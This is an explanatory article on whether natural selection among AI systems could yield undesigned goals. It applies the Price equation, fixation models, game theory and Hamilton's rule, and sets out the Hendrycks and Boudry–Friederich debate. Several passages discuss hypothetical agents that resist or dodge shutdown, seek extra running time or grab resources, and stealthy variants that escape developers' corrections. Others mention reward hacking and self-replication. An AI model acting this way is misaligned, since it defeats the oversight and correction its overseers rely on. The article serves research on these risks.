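# Can competing populations of AI systems evolve goals that nobody designed?

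## What selection among AI systems means

A population evolves by natural selection when its members differ from one another, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants. Charles Darwin developed the idea to explain plants and animals, but it does not depend on life. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler speculated that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have since explored the idea more rigorously, because people now copy, modify, compare and discard AI systems in very large numbers. They disagree about how much such a process can produce. Selection can plainly change how the members of a population behave, but it is harder to settle whether it can also give AI systems goals that no designer chose.

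Selection occurs when people or circumstances cause some variants in a population to be copied or kept more than others because of how they differ. Heredity is the tendency of copies to resemble their originals. A variant's fitness is the expected number of copies or successors it leaves. A generation is one round of copying with variation, followed by selection. A lineage is a line of AI systems, each of which a person or program made by copying and changing an earlier one.

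### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual statement of when selection leads to evolution comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three requirements in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ (variation). Those differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential reproduction). Parents' fitness, meaning how much they contribute to later generations, must correlate with their offspring's (heredity). In 1978, Lewontin reworded the heredity requirement to refer to the varying traits instead of fitness (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Selection*). Writers on AI mostly use a version close to the later one.

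The AI models on Hugging Face already appear to meet all three conditions. Developers publish models on this website, and other developers fine-tune them, which means training them a little further for a particular job. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million of these models. The models differ in their licences and the languages they handle, which is variation. Models in the same family share more traits than unrelated models do, which is heredity. Some families are far larger than others, so reproduction is unequal.

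Unequal reproduction counts as selection only when models leave more descendants because of their traits. A model may also have many descendants because it came out in a week without rivals. The family trees also show steady trends: licences moved from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, multilingual models gave way to English-only ones, and the descriptions that accompany models became shorter and more standardised. Such trends can arise without selection. If most people who fine-tune a multilingual model use English text, the population shifts towards English even when every model leaves the same number of descendants. The Price equation, a formula from population genetics, separates change due to selection from change introduced between a model and its descendants.

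Lewontin noted that his conditions for selection specify no mechanism of inheritance and do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection can also act on things that are not alive. In one of Lewontin's examples, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues placed RNA in a solution with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it, and occasional copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a substance that inhibits copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal amounts, 41 minutes at those rates would give the ordinary RNA 10 doublings and the mutant 20.5, so the mutant would outnumber it by about 1,450 to one. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. Selection quickly changed what the RNA population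 could do, even though RNA has no goals, so showing that AI systems satisfy Lewontin's conditions does not settle whether they can evolve goals.

The conditions also don't always predict whether a population will change, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects counterexamples in both directions. A variant that leaves the same number of offspring as its rivals, but in half the time, will spread despite the equal counts. A population can also meet every condition and stay the same because selection keeps several variants in balance. The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out that the individuals that leave many offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them, a problem that seems especially relevant to AI. A popular model could have thousands of descendants, nearly all of them retrained so heavily that they have lost the trait of interest.

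### What AI systems inherit

Animals inherit mainly DNA, but an AI system can inherit several kinds of material, some easier to change than others. The weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and anyone who has the file can copy them exactly. A fine-tuned variant starts from those weights and alters them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that attaches to a larger model, and a merge combines the weights of several models, like an offspring with any number of parents. Outside the weights, a system can inherit its system prompt (standing instructions in ordinary language), the notes an agent keeps as memory, the tools it can call and the code that runs it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list most of these as things that can persist from one instance to the next. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage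 records for these items, and safety assessors to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

Researchers already evolve some prompts and programs deliberately. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes two methods, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, that improve prompts through repeated variation and selection. It also describes AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations until they rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

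Philosophers of biology call a thing that is copied a replicator. An interactor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains, is a whole that interacts directly with its environment in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. A running agent is an interactor, and its files are the replicators. One agent may carry weights from one company, a prompt from another and a memory that it wrote itself, each with its own ancestry. A new behaviour could therefore spread through thousands of agents in a shared prompt while their weights stayed the same, and an investigator who compared only the weights would miss it.

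Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that heredity, which he calls retention, requires only similarity between successive versions. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because its makers reuse architecture, data and training environments. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that this satisfies Lewontin's minimum but doubt that it matters much. They argue that selection is weaker when developers borrow improvements from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent, and when they replace a design wholesale, as they sometimes do. AI systems can also pass on what they acquired during use. This is another difference from biology, but it may strengthen selection. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. A copy of that agent made afterwards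 starts with the revisions.

### Training inside one model

A language model gets most of its abilities from training, which adjusts the weights of a single model in many small steps that lower its error. This is not selection in the sense used here, because no population of models competes during the training run. The nearest biological counterpart to training is development, the growth of one organism from an egg. Selection does occur when a company trains ten versions of a model and keeps the best.

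The analogy is imperfect, because selection also happens within development. Lewontin observed that cell types in a growing body divide at different rates, and that a tumour is a line of cells that crowds out its neighbours. So whether a process counts as selection depends on the population being considered. For the question of competing AI systems, the relevant population is finished models and agents.

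Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction mathematically. He begins with one model whose weights no longer change and asks what predicting the next word (strictly, the next token) requires of it. The lowest error the model can reach has two parts. One is uncertainty that no model could remove. The other arises when the model lumps together situations that its training text distinguishes, and it disappears exactly when the model stops doing so. He then asks what competition between model lineages would add, under stated assumptions about variation, heredity and selection. His experiments use very small models and a handful of translated books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, so they provide little direct evidence about commercial systems. The distinction still applies to those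 systems, because training alone can push a model towards a particular internal organisation without any competing models. A surprising trait in an AI system is therefore not evidence of selection unless someone shows that the trait became more common because systems with it left more copies.

### Telling a goal from a habit

Behaviour is what a system does in given circumstances. A capability is something it can do, whether or not it ever does. A goal is an outcome that a system pursues by different means when circumstances change. A drive is a goal, such as staying in operation, that appears across many tasks and situations.

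These definitions suggest a way to tell a goal from a habit, meaning a fixed response left by earlier selection or training. Suppose an agent copies its files to a backup server whenever it receives notice of a shutdown. An experimenter can remove the server. An agent with only the habit will keep issuing the same useless command. If the agent instead looks for another server, asks its operator for a delay, or interferes with the shutdown, the evidence for a goal is much stronger. The experimenter can also secure the files in advance. An agent whose goal is to preserve them would then have no reason to copy them again, so copying them anyway suggests a habit. Neither result is conclusive after one trial, because a large enough set of habits can look like a goal. The experimenter should therefore choose circumstances that neither training nor earlier selection covered.

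A chess program passes this test on the chessboard, because when its opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. Boudry and Friederich would say it has a goal only in a thin sense, since it has no conception of what it is or how it relates to the world. They call a system "selfish" in the full sense only if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals. Hendrycks uses the same word for behaviour that spreads a system's information at others' expense, whether or not the behaviour is intentional. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. Boudry and Friederich's disagreement with Hendrycks comes partly from this difference in vocabulary. Evidence that a system is selfish in Hendrycks's sense would not establish that it has a goal, let alone a drive.

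### How a goal can be undesigned

An undesigned goal is one that no designer specified, deliberately rewarded or chose to keep. If a developer notices an accidental trait and still uses the systems that have it to produce the next generation, the developer has chosen to keep it, and it no longer counts as undesigned. A population can acquire a trait that nobody chose in roughly three ways.

A trait may help an AI system persist or spread. Hendrycks notes that people are more likely to adopt a product if it is useful or appears useful. Buyers who cannot tell the difference will unintentionally reward the appearance of usefulness.

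A trait that nobody selected may also spread because it is linked to one that people did select, which makes it a correlated trait. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts livestock with AI. Farmers bred animals for traits that had no bearing on human control over their reproduction. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may also make it better at deceiving people and escaping control. The comparison with livestock cannot establish that link, which has to be tested empirically.

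A trait may also spread by chance, which biologists call drift and distinguish from selection. Suppose two versions of a model score equally well, and a developer picks one by coin toss and builds all later models on it. Those models may then inherit that version's quirks. If every member of the population eventually descends from one variant, the population has reached fixation, but fixation alone does not show that the variant was better at anything.

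### Breeders and ecosystems

Which of these routes matters most depends on who does the selecting. In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control copying. For example, a company acts as a breeder when it tests candidate models and builds its next release from the winner. In an ecosystem scenario, systems succeed by persisting and spreading in an open environment, and people have little or no control over copying. Programs that copied themselves from server to server, with variations, and competed for computing time would form such an ecosystem.

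Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction with the word "domestication", using control of reproduction as their criterion. They treat domestication as a matter of degree. House cats, for example, are incompletely domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Domestication also doesn't imply safety, since an army that selected AI systems for lethality would have fully domesticated them.

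### Where the three positions part

Hendrycks argues, as do Müller and colleagues, that selection is likely to favour AI systems that promote their own survival at human expense. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI evolution has so far been a form of breeding, and that breeders can select for docility as well as performance. A third position is that selection plays only a minor part. Its best-known argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A system could therefore come to preserve itself even if none of its ancestors had competed for survival. Exact copying also supports this position, because selection cannot favour one copy over another when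 all are identical.

The first two camps agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but disagree about how near it is and how well breeding protects against it. Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, though it grants that evolution did not produce this ability. It also argues that breeders will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures easy to miss. Boudry thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related, whereas natural selection has a record of producing selfish creatures.

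The competing views of where a drive comes from imply different observations. If selection creates a drive, it should grow over generations as systems that have it leave more copies, provided designers fail to breed it out. Boudry and Friederich say they know of no compelling reason to expect this to happen with deception. If training or reasoning creates the drive, it could appear in a single capable model that has never had a competitor.

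## The models used to analyse selection

A drive can become more common in a population of AI systems because the systems that have it leave more copies, or because training and use keep adding it to systems that lacked it. Counting the systems with the drive can't distinguish these causes. In 1970, George Price published an equation that separates their contributions. Biologists use it alongside models of how fast a variant spreads, how often chance determines whether it spreads or disappears, and what happens when its success depends on its neighbours. Researchers can apply these models to AI systems once they have decided what counts as a member of the population and what counts as a copy.

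### The Price equation

The Price equation compares a population with its descendants one generation later. Each member has a fitness, w, and a score, z, for the trait of interest. A bar over a letter means the average across the population, and Δ means a change. The average trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The term Cov(w,z)/w̄ is the change due to selection. The covariance is positive if members with higher scores tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Dividing by the average fitness, w̄, removes the effect of overall population growth or shrinkage.

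The term E(wΔz)/w̄ is the change due to transmission, which includes every way copies differ from their originals. For each member, Δz is the average score of its copies minus its own score. E averages over the population, and the w inside it gives more weight to members that leave more copies.

Frank (2012) derives both terms in a few lines in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. If a type makes up a fraction q of the population, its descendants make up q′ = qw/w̄ of the next generation. The new average score is the sum of q′z′ over all types, where z′ is the average score of a type's descendants, and the old average is the sum of qz. The difference between the averages is the sum of a selection term, which comes from changes in the fractions, and a transmission term, which comes from changes in the scores. A descendant may also have several ancestors, each assigned a share of it,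 so the equation applies to a model that a developer made by merging others.

In an invented population of 100 agents, 10 seek extra running time. The seekers leave an average of 1.2 copies each, and the others leave 1.0. If each seeker scores 1 and every other agent scores 0, the average score is the seekers' share of the population, 0.10. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02. The covariance of fitness and score is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or 0.12 − 0.102 = 0.018. Dividing this by the average fitness of 1.02 gives 0.0176, so selection raises the seekers' share by about 1.8 percentage points. Counting the copies gives the same answer, since 12 of the 102, or 11.8%, come from seekers.

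Suppose developers also remove the trait from 5% of the seekers' copies. Seekers' copies now score 0.95 on average, so Δz is −0.05 for seekers and zero for the rest. The transmission term is 0.1 × 1.2 × (−0.05)/1.02, or about −0.6 points, which reduces the total rise to about 1.2 points.

In this example, the trait would stop spreading if at least about 17% of the seekers' copies were corrected. Call the seekers' advantage s (here 0.2) and the corrected fraction of their copies c. While seekers are rare, average fitness is close to 1, so their share multiplies by about (1 + s)(1 − c) each generation and grows unless c is at least s/(1 + s). A lower rate of correction still limits the trait. At 5%, the seekers' share would climb to 70% and stay there, because at that point correction removes as many seekers as selection adds.

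The 17% figure assumes that developers catch the same fraction of copies in every generation. That assumption fails if selection also favours variants that are harder to detect. Suppose seekers are rare, and 1% of them are stealthy and pass on their stealth. Developers remove the trait from 20% of the copies of ordinary seekers but from only 2% of the copies of stealthy ones. Ordinary seekers then multiply by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 per generation, and stealthy ones by 1.2 × 0.98, or about 1.18. The total number of seekers falls by about a third over the first 16 generations, which would look like success to the developers. By the 26th generation there are more seekers than at the start, because the stealthy ones have kept multiplying.

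Transmission can also add a trait. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses "Lamarckian evolution" for cases where later models or agents inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. If 5% of the copies of the 90 other agents picked up the habit of seeking running time, the transmission term would gain about 4.4 points, two and a half times the contribution of selection. A researcher who credited the whole rise to competition would be mostly wrong. A drive that training or reasoning keeps producing would also appear mainly in the transmission term, which matters for the dispute over where drives come from.

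Critics of the Price equation say that it is true but empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win, you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank himself calls the equation a mathematical tautology, but replies that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more useful form. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, argues that the equation's purpose is to define selection, and that predictions need further assumptions about mechanism. Both sides accept that the equation alone is not enough to forecast anything. The 1.2 copies and the 5% correction rate in the example were invented, and a real study would have to measure them.

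Gardner also points out that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the trait. Here the variance is 0.09 and the slope 0.2, which gives 0.018 again. The variance is largest when half the population has the trait and zero when all or none of it does. Selection therefore works slowly on a rare trait and cannot create one that is absent.

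### How many generations a trait needs

Following a trait over many generations requires an assumption about its future fitness. The simplest is that carriers keep a constant advantage s and always pass the trait on. By Frank's rule for q′, if carriers have a share p, their next share is p(1 + s)/w̄, and everyone else's is (1 − p)/w̄. Dividing one by the other cancels w̄, so the odds, p/(1 − p), multiply by exactly 1 + s in each generation. The number of generations needed is therefore

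n = ln(final odds ÷ initial odds) / ln(1 + s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A trait carried by 1 agent in 10,000 has odds of 1 to 9,999, and one carried by half the population has odds of 1 to 1, so the odds must grow 9,999-fold. With a 10% advantage this takes 9.21/0.0953, or about 97 generations. With a 1% advantage it takes about 926. How long that is in calendar time depends on how quickly people or programs copy and compare the systems.

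With the 10% advantage, the trait takes about half of the 97 generations to reach 1% of the population. An auditor who examined 100 random agents in generation 40 would more likely than not find no carriers. The share later grows much faster in absolute terms, rising from 10% to 50% in about 23 generations.

The formula also shows that a trait's spread depends heavily on how long its advantage lasts. A developer who replaces the whole population with a new design every 20 generations would interrupt the spread of either trait long before it became common, unless the new design inherited it. This supports Boudry and Friederich's point about wholesale replacement, although how strongly depends on how much the new design takes from its predecessors.

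### Chance in small populations

The calculations so far have used average numbers of copies, but a single carrier may by chance leave none. The Moran process is a standard model of this randomness. It keeps the population at a fixed size, N. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* describes how, at each step, one member reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces another member chosen at random. The steps repeat until the whole population is of one type.

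The chance that a single new variant reaches fixation, which *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* gives for this process, is

P = [1 − 1/(1 + s)] / [1 − 1/(1 + s)^N]

A variant with no advantage has a 1/N chance of taking over, which is 5% in a population of 20 agents. A 10% advantage raises the chance to about 11%, so even then the variant disappears about nine times out of ten. With a 1% advantage the chance is 5.5%, which an experimenter could hardly distinguish from the 5% expected with no advantage. A variant that leaves 10% fewer copies than its rivals still takes over about 1.5% of the time.

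Suppose a company finds that all 20 of its agents have inherited an odd trait from one ancestor. This is weak evidence that the trait helped, because in a population this small, a trait with a 10% advantage is only about twice as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one. In a population of 1,000, the same observation would be much stronger evidence, because the neutral trait's probability of fixation drops to 0.1% while the favoured trait's stays near 9%. Repeating the experiment from the same starting point would also help, since chance alone should fix different traits in different runs.

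### Traits that rise together

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations some of the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails, which are traits correlated with tameness.

Cov(w,z) cannot distinguish a trait that raises fitness from one that merely accompanies it. Frank traces much of the modern work on this problem to a widely cited article by Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold. Their method uses multiple regression to estimate a selection gradient for each trait, which is its association with fitness when the other measured traits stay constant. For two traits, the expected change in the second is

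Δz̄₂ = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Here β₁ and β₂ are the two selection gradients, G₂₂ is the inherited variation in the second trait, and G₂₁ is the inherited covariance between the traits. If the second trait has no effect on fitness, β₂ is zero, but the trait still changes by G₂₁β₁.

Suppose developers breed agents by selecting for skill, with a gradient of 0.2, and ignore how strongly the agents resist interruption. Put both traits on scales where the inherited variance is 1, and let their covariance be 0.5. In one generation, skill rises by 0.2 and resistance by 0.1. The developers can hold resistance steady by selecting against it with a gradient of −0.1, but this also reduces the gain in skill by a quarter, to 0.15. If the covariance were zero or negative, selecting for skill would not raise resistance, and the developers would not have to give up any skill to keep the agents docile. The dispute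 over whether breeders can have both performance and docility therefore depends partly on the covariance, which researchers could try to measure.

Omitting a trait can bias the regression. If developers record skill and resistance but not, say, the length of an agent's plans, an effect of planning may appear to be an effect of resistance. Changing one trait experimentally while holding the others fixed is a better test of cause.

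In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) used the Price equation to track correlated traits during the training of a single model. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Their population is the model's possible responses, and a response's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The algebra is the same as for competition between AI systems, although here the selection is among one model's responses.

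Their clearest demonstration is a simulation that gave each response a hidden quality, which determined its chance of reward, and a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait spread when they made it more common among high-quality responses and declined when they made it more common among low-quality ones.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers, whether or not these matched the suggestion. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When the suggestions in training were right 25% of the time or less, suggestions had almost no effect on the models' answers. The Price equation accounted for the change in the suggestion's influence to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means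 the suggestion always decides the answer.

That result fits the idea of hitchhiking less closely than the simulation does. The sample question has four options, so following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, while following one that is right a quarter of the time does not. Training strengthened the tendency to follow suggestions because it earned reward, although the experimenters never meant to reward deference. For AI populations, this suggests checking whether an unwanted trait helps systems score well on the developers' tests before treating it as a harmless by-product of selection for another trait.

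### When success depends on rivals

A strategy's advantage is often not constant, because its payoff depends on how common the strategy is. Replicator dynamics is the usual model for this. A strategy's share of the population, x, changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is its current payoff and f̄ is the population's average payoff. Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, which can change the payoffs of all strategies.

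Suppose pairs of agents compete for a block of spare computing time worth 4 units. Each agent either grabs the block or yields. If both yield, they split it, but if both grab it, they interfere with each other and both lose. The table gives the payoff to the agent in the left-hand column.

| | Rival grabs | Rival yields |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Agent grabs** | −1 | 4 |
| **Agent yields** | 0 | 2 |

If almost everyone yields, a rare grabber gets 4 while the others get 2, so grabbing spreads. If almost everyone grabs, a rare agent that yields gets 0 while the others get −1, so yielding spreads. The two strategies do equally well when two-thirds of the agents grab, and the population settles there. Selection therefore leaves each agent with an average payoff of two-thirds, compared with 2 if everyone yielded.

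A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. More exactly, the strategy must do at least as well against itself as any alternative does against it. If an alternative does equally well, the strategy must do better against that alternative than the alternative does against itself. Grabbing with probability two-thirds passes this test, but always grabbing and always yielding both fail it.

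An operator who controls the payoffs can change the result. A penalty of more than 2 units for every grab makes yielding stable, because a rare grabber among agents that yield would then get less than 2. The penalty has to reach grabbers reliably, so variants that escape detection are a problem here too.

*Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* connects payoffs with copying by setting fitness equal to a baseline plus the product of the payoff and the strength of selection. With a baseline of 1 and a strength of 0.05, a rare grabber has a fitness of 1.2 against 1.1 for the rest, an advantage of about 9%. This advantage shrinks as grabbers multiply and disappears when they make up two-thirds of the population, so applying the formula for the number of generations to the 9% figure would wrongly predict a near-complete takeover.

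### Help between copies

AI agents may also affect one another's chances by helping. William Hamilton worked out when selection favours help that is costly to the helper. Suppose helping reduces an agent's fitness by C and raises its partner's by B. Hamilton's rule is that helping spreads if

rB > C

where r is the relatedness of the two agents. The rule follows from the covariance in the Price equation. An agent's fitness falls by C if it helps and rises by B if its partner helps, so the covariance between helping and fitness equals the variance in helping multiplied by rB − C. Gardner explains that r in this calculation is a regression coefficient, which measures how well an agent's own inherited trait predicts its partner's.

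If helping reduces an agent's own copies by 0.10 and gives its partner 0.15 more, helping spreads when agents always meet others with the same trait, because relatedness (r) is then 1. It declines when r is 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.15 is 0.075, which is less than 0.10. Relatedness depends on whether partners resemble each other in the trait more than random members of the population do. It is therefore zero when agents meet at random, even if most of them run on the same weights. Two agents could share every weight and still be unrelated with respect to a helping instruction in their prompts.

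Biologists long argued over whether kinship or competition between groups explains such help. Gardner reports that the Price equation has largely settled the debate by showing that the two explanations are different ways of describing the same total change. The group version is useful for AI because companies may compete with each other while the agents inside each company also compete.

Two hypothetical companies have 100 agents each. In the first, 80 helpful agents leave 1.4 copies each and 20 selfish ones leave 1.5. In the second, 20 helpful agents leave 0.8 copies each and 80 selfish ones leave 0.9. Selfish agents leave more copies each in both companies, so the helpful share falls within each company. But the helpful share across the two companies rises from 50% to about 56%, because the company with more helpful agents grows faster. An investigator who studied only one company would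 wrongly conclude that the helpful share was falling in the whole population.

### The error threshold

Every model so far treats the trait as a single item that a copy either has or lacks. But a complicated trait may depend on many parts, any of which can change during copying. The quasispecies model, which the chemist Manfred Eigen developed in the 1970s, gives each possible sequence of parts its own reproductive rate and lets copying errors turn one sequence into another. The population usually ends up as a quasispecies, a cloud of related variants around a successful sequence. *A comparison between the quasi-species evolution and stochastic quantization of fields* (2010) includes a number for the strength of selection. When that number is zero, all sequences reproduce at the same rate.

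If errors are too frequent, selection cannot hold the best sequence in place. Suppose it leaves σ times as many copies as the rest, and each of its L parts has a probability u of changing in any one copy. A complete copy then has a probability of (1 − u)^L of being intact. Ignoring the rare errors that restore a broken sequence, the best sequence persists only if

σ(1 − u)^L > 1

This limit is the error threshold. For small u, the expected number of errors per copy, Lu, must be less than ln σ. With 100 parts and a 1% chance of change in each, only 37% of copies are intact, so the sequence needs to leave about 2.7 times as many copies as its rivals. If it leaves only 20% more copies than its rivals, the chance of change in each part can be no more than about 0.18%.

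The threshold has the same form as the rule for developers' corrections. If σ is 1 + s, the trait disappears when at least s/(1 + s) of copies lose it, whether through a developer's correction or an error. With a 20% advantage, the threshold is again about 17%.

Copying weights exactly avoids this obstacle, but retraining, merging and rewriting prompts can each alter many parts at once. A delicate combination of traits would need a large advantage to survive repeated changes like these. The limit weakens if a trait has backup parts or if many different sequences produce it, and both may be common in neural networks. A broad tendency could therefore survive changes that would destroy a precise plan.

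### Applying the models to lineages of language models

Dalla Riva applies the Price equation and quasispecies theory to whole trained models. He treats fine-tuning, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and next-generation training as reproduction. The trait he tracks is a model's encoding, meaning which states of the world it distinguishes and which it treats as the same.

He sets out conditions under which the biological results carry over:

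- Each model keeps a fixed encoding while people use and evaluate it.
- Its fitness depends only on how well that encoding performs, and not on how common the encoding is.
- Developers choose parent models with a probability proportional to their fitness.
- Descendants inherit the parent's encoding, apart from random changes whose probabilities depend only on the current encoding.

Under these conditions, selection tends to favour lineages that preserve the distinctions their tasks require. The population may still get stuck, because it can only reach encodings through the available changes.

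Dalla Riva thinks some departures from these conditions do little harm. For example, engineers who borrow a good architecture from a competitor speed up the search without changing its target. He considers three others serious: success that depends strongly on what rivals do, tasks that change quickly, and interventions that change what developers are selecting for. The commercial market for language models plausibly has all three. The grabbing game breaks his second condition, as would any market in which a model earns less as similar models multiply. He therefore offers the theory as a guide to controlled experiments and does not claim that commercial models satisfy its assumptions.

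His model also separates the text used to train an AI system from the tests that decide whether its lineage continues. Some distinctions matter little for predicting the next word but a great deal in a test. To study this, he trained very small language models on programs written in Lisp, a language that relies heavily on matching brackets. Each had an inheritable training recipe that set the proportion of its training code that kept its brackets. None of the training code was labelled correct or incorrect. He selected models by how much better they predicted valid code than code with scrambled brackets.

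Models trained without brackets scored about zero on this test. The score was 0.46 when 10% of the training code had brackets and 0.78 when all of it did. Over 25 generations of selection, the population's average proportion of training code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. As in the Price equation, the part of each generation's change due to selection is exactly the covariance between fitness and this proportion, divided by average fitness.

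The experiment shows that selection on finished models can change how their descendants are trained, even when the test never measures the recipe directly. The result depends on changes to the recipe that raise test scores also improving the ability being tested, as more bracketed code did. Dalla Riva notes that this relation can fail, for example through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Selection would then favour recipes that produce models that exploit the flaw. He also cautions that a model can preserve every relevant distinction about the world and still mislead people, so his theory does not guarantee that selection for accuracy will produce honesty.

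### Traits and goals

In these models, a trait can be anything measurable. In the invented population of 100 agents, "seeks extra running time" could describe a habit in some agents and a goal in others. If both kinds leave 1.2 copies, the Price equation gives a rise of 1.8 points whether the trait is a habit or a goal, and the formulas for generations and fixation don't change either. An experimenter could score each agent on a test for goals and use that score as z. The equation would then track the share of agents that pass, but the evidence that passing indicates a goal would come from the test's design.

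The mathematics also leaves out whether anyone intended the result. The seekers could have a fitness of 1.2 because developers knowingly preferred them, because customers kept them running without noticing the trait, or because they copied themselves. The Price equation is the same in all three cases, although only the last two could give the population a goal that nobody designed.

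## The case that selection will favour self-serving AI

Selection spreads whatever traits lead to more copies, but the mathematics doesn't specify which traits those are. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that among AI systems they would include deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power. In 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion from the examples of antibiotics, livestock and viruses. Both arguments combine the theory of selection with claims about how companies, armies and customers behave, and those claims need separate evidence.

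### Premises and conclusion

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may be a dominant force in AI development because competition among companies and states will weaken their safety measures. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. In his lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), he adds that natural selection inevitably causes some misalignment, a mismatch between what AI systems do and what people want from them.

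He thinks people can predict this without knowing how future AI will work, much as astronomers predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity. Since AI systems can easily meet Lewontin's three conditions, he thinks the remaining question is how intense selection will be. It will be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different kinds, and if their makers compete hard. He also concludes that a few careful developers cannot solve the problem, because less scrupulous agents built by others will outcompete theirs.

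That last step holds only if the less scrupulous agents have an advantage. If they leave fewer copies than their rivals, the same theory predicts that they will dwindle. Hendrycks argues for most of his paper that the less scrupulous agents will have the advantage.

### A technical sense of "selfish"

Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. A gene for sparing all cubs would become rarer, because males carrying it would have fewer cubs of their own. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, even without intent, so the killing is selfish in his sense. An animal's information is its genes, while an AI system's could be its weights, its code or a design that engineers imitate.

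The definition counts some unexpected things as selfish. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because it protects relatives that share its genes. AI systems that helped one another and neglected people would count as selfish. A system that automated a job and left someone unemployed would often count as selfish too, even if it had no concept of humans.

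If selfishness is defined this way, the premise that selection produces it follows almost entirely from the theory. Traits that increase the spread of a system's information will, other things being equal, spread. But the theory does not show that this must come at the expense of others. A cheap, accurate and honest assistant also spreads its own information when satisfied customers order more of it, and usefulness is the first item on Hendrycks's list of traits that could help AI systems spread. To predict that harmful traits will win, he needs facts about what gets AI systems copied.

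Selfishness in this sense does not imply any particular drive, and selfish behaviour could consist entirely of habits. Hendrycks makes this point in an appendix, where he distinguishes selfishness from self-preservation, power-seeking and collusion. Selection can produce bees that give up their lives, and it made elephants much smaller and less powerful in places without predators. An agent might spread better by giving resources to varied successors than by hoarding them. Hendrycks's claim in his slides that self-preservation, deception and power-seeking help information to spread is therefore an empirical claim about certain environments.

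### Why harmful traits might pay

Hendrycks imagines companies giving AI agents open-ended tasks with constraints such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies use a weaker constraint, "don't get caught breaking the law". The loosely constrained agent has all the strict agent's options and a few more, so it should do better whenever an undetected crime is profitable.

This argument is sound decision theory for an agent that chooses perfectly, provided nobody reacts to its extra options. Such an agent can ignore any option that would hurt it. But customers and courts do react. A client about to hand over its bank accounts may pay more for an agent that cannot steal, so the constraint can help that agent win the contract. Real agents may also choose badly, for example by misjudging their chances of escaping detection.

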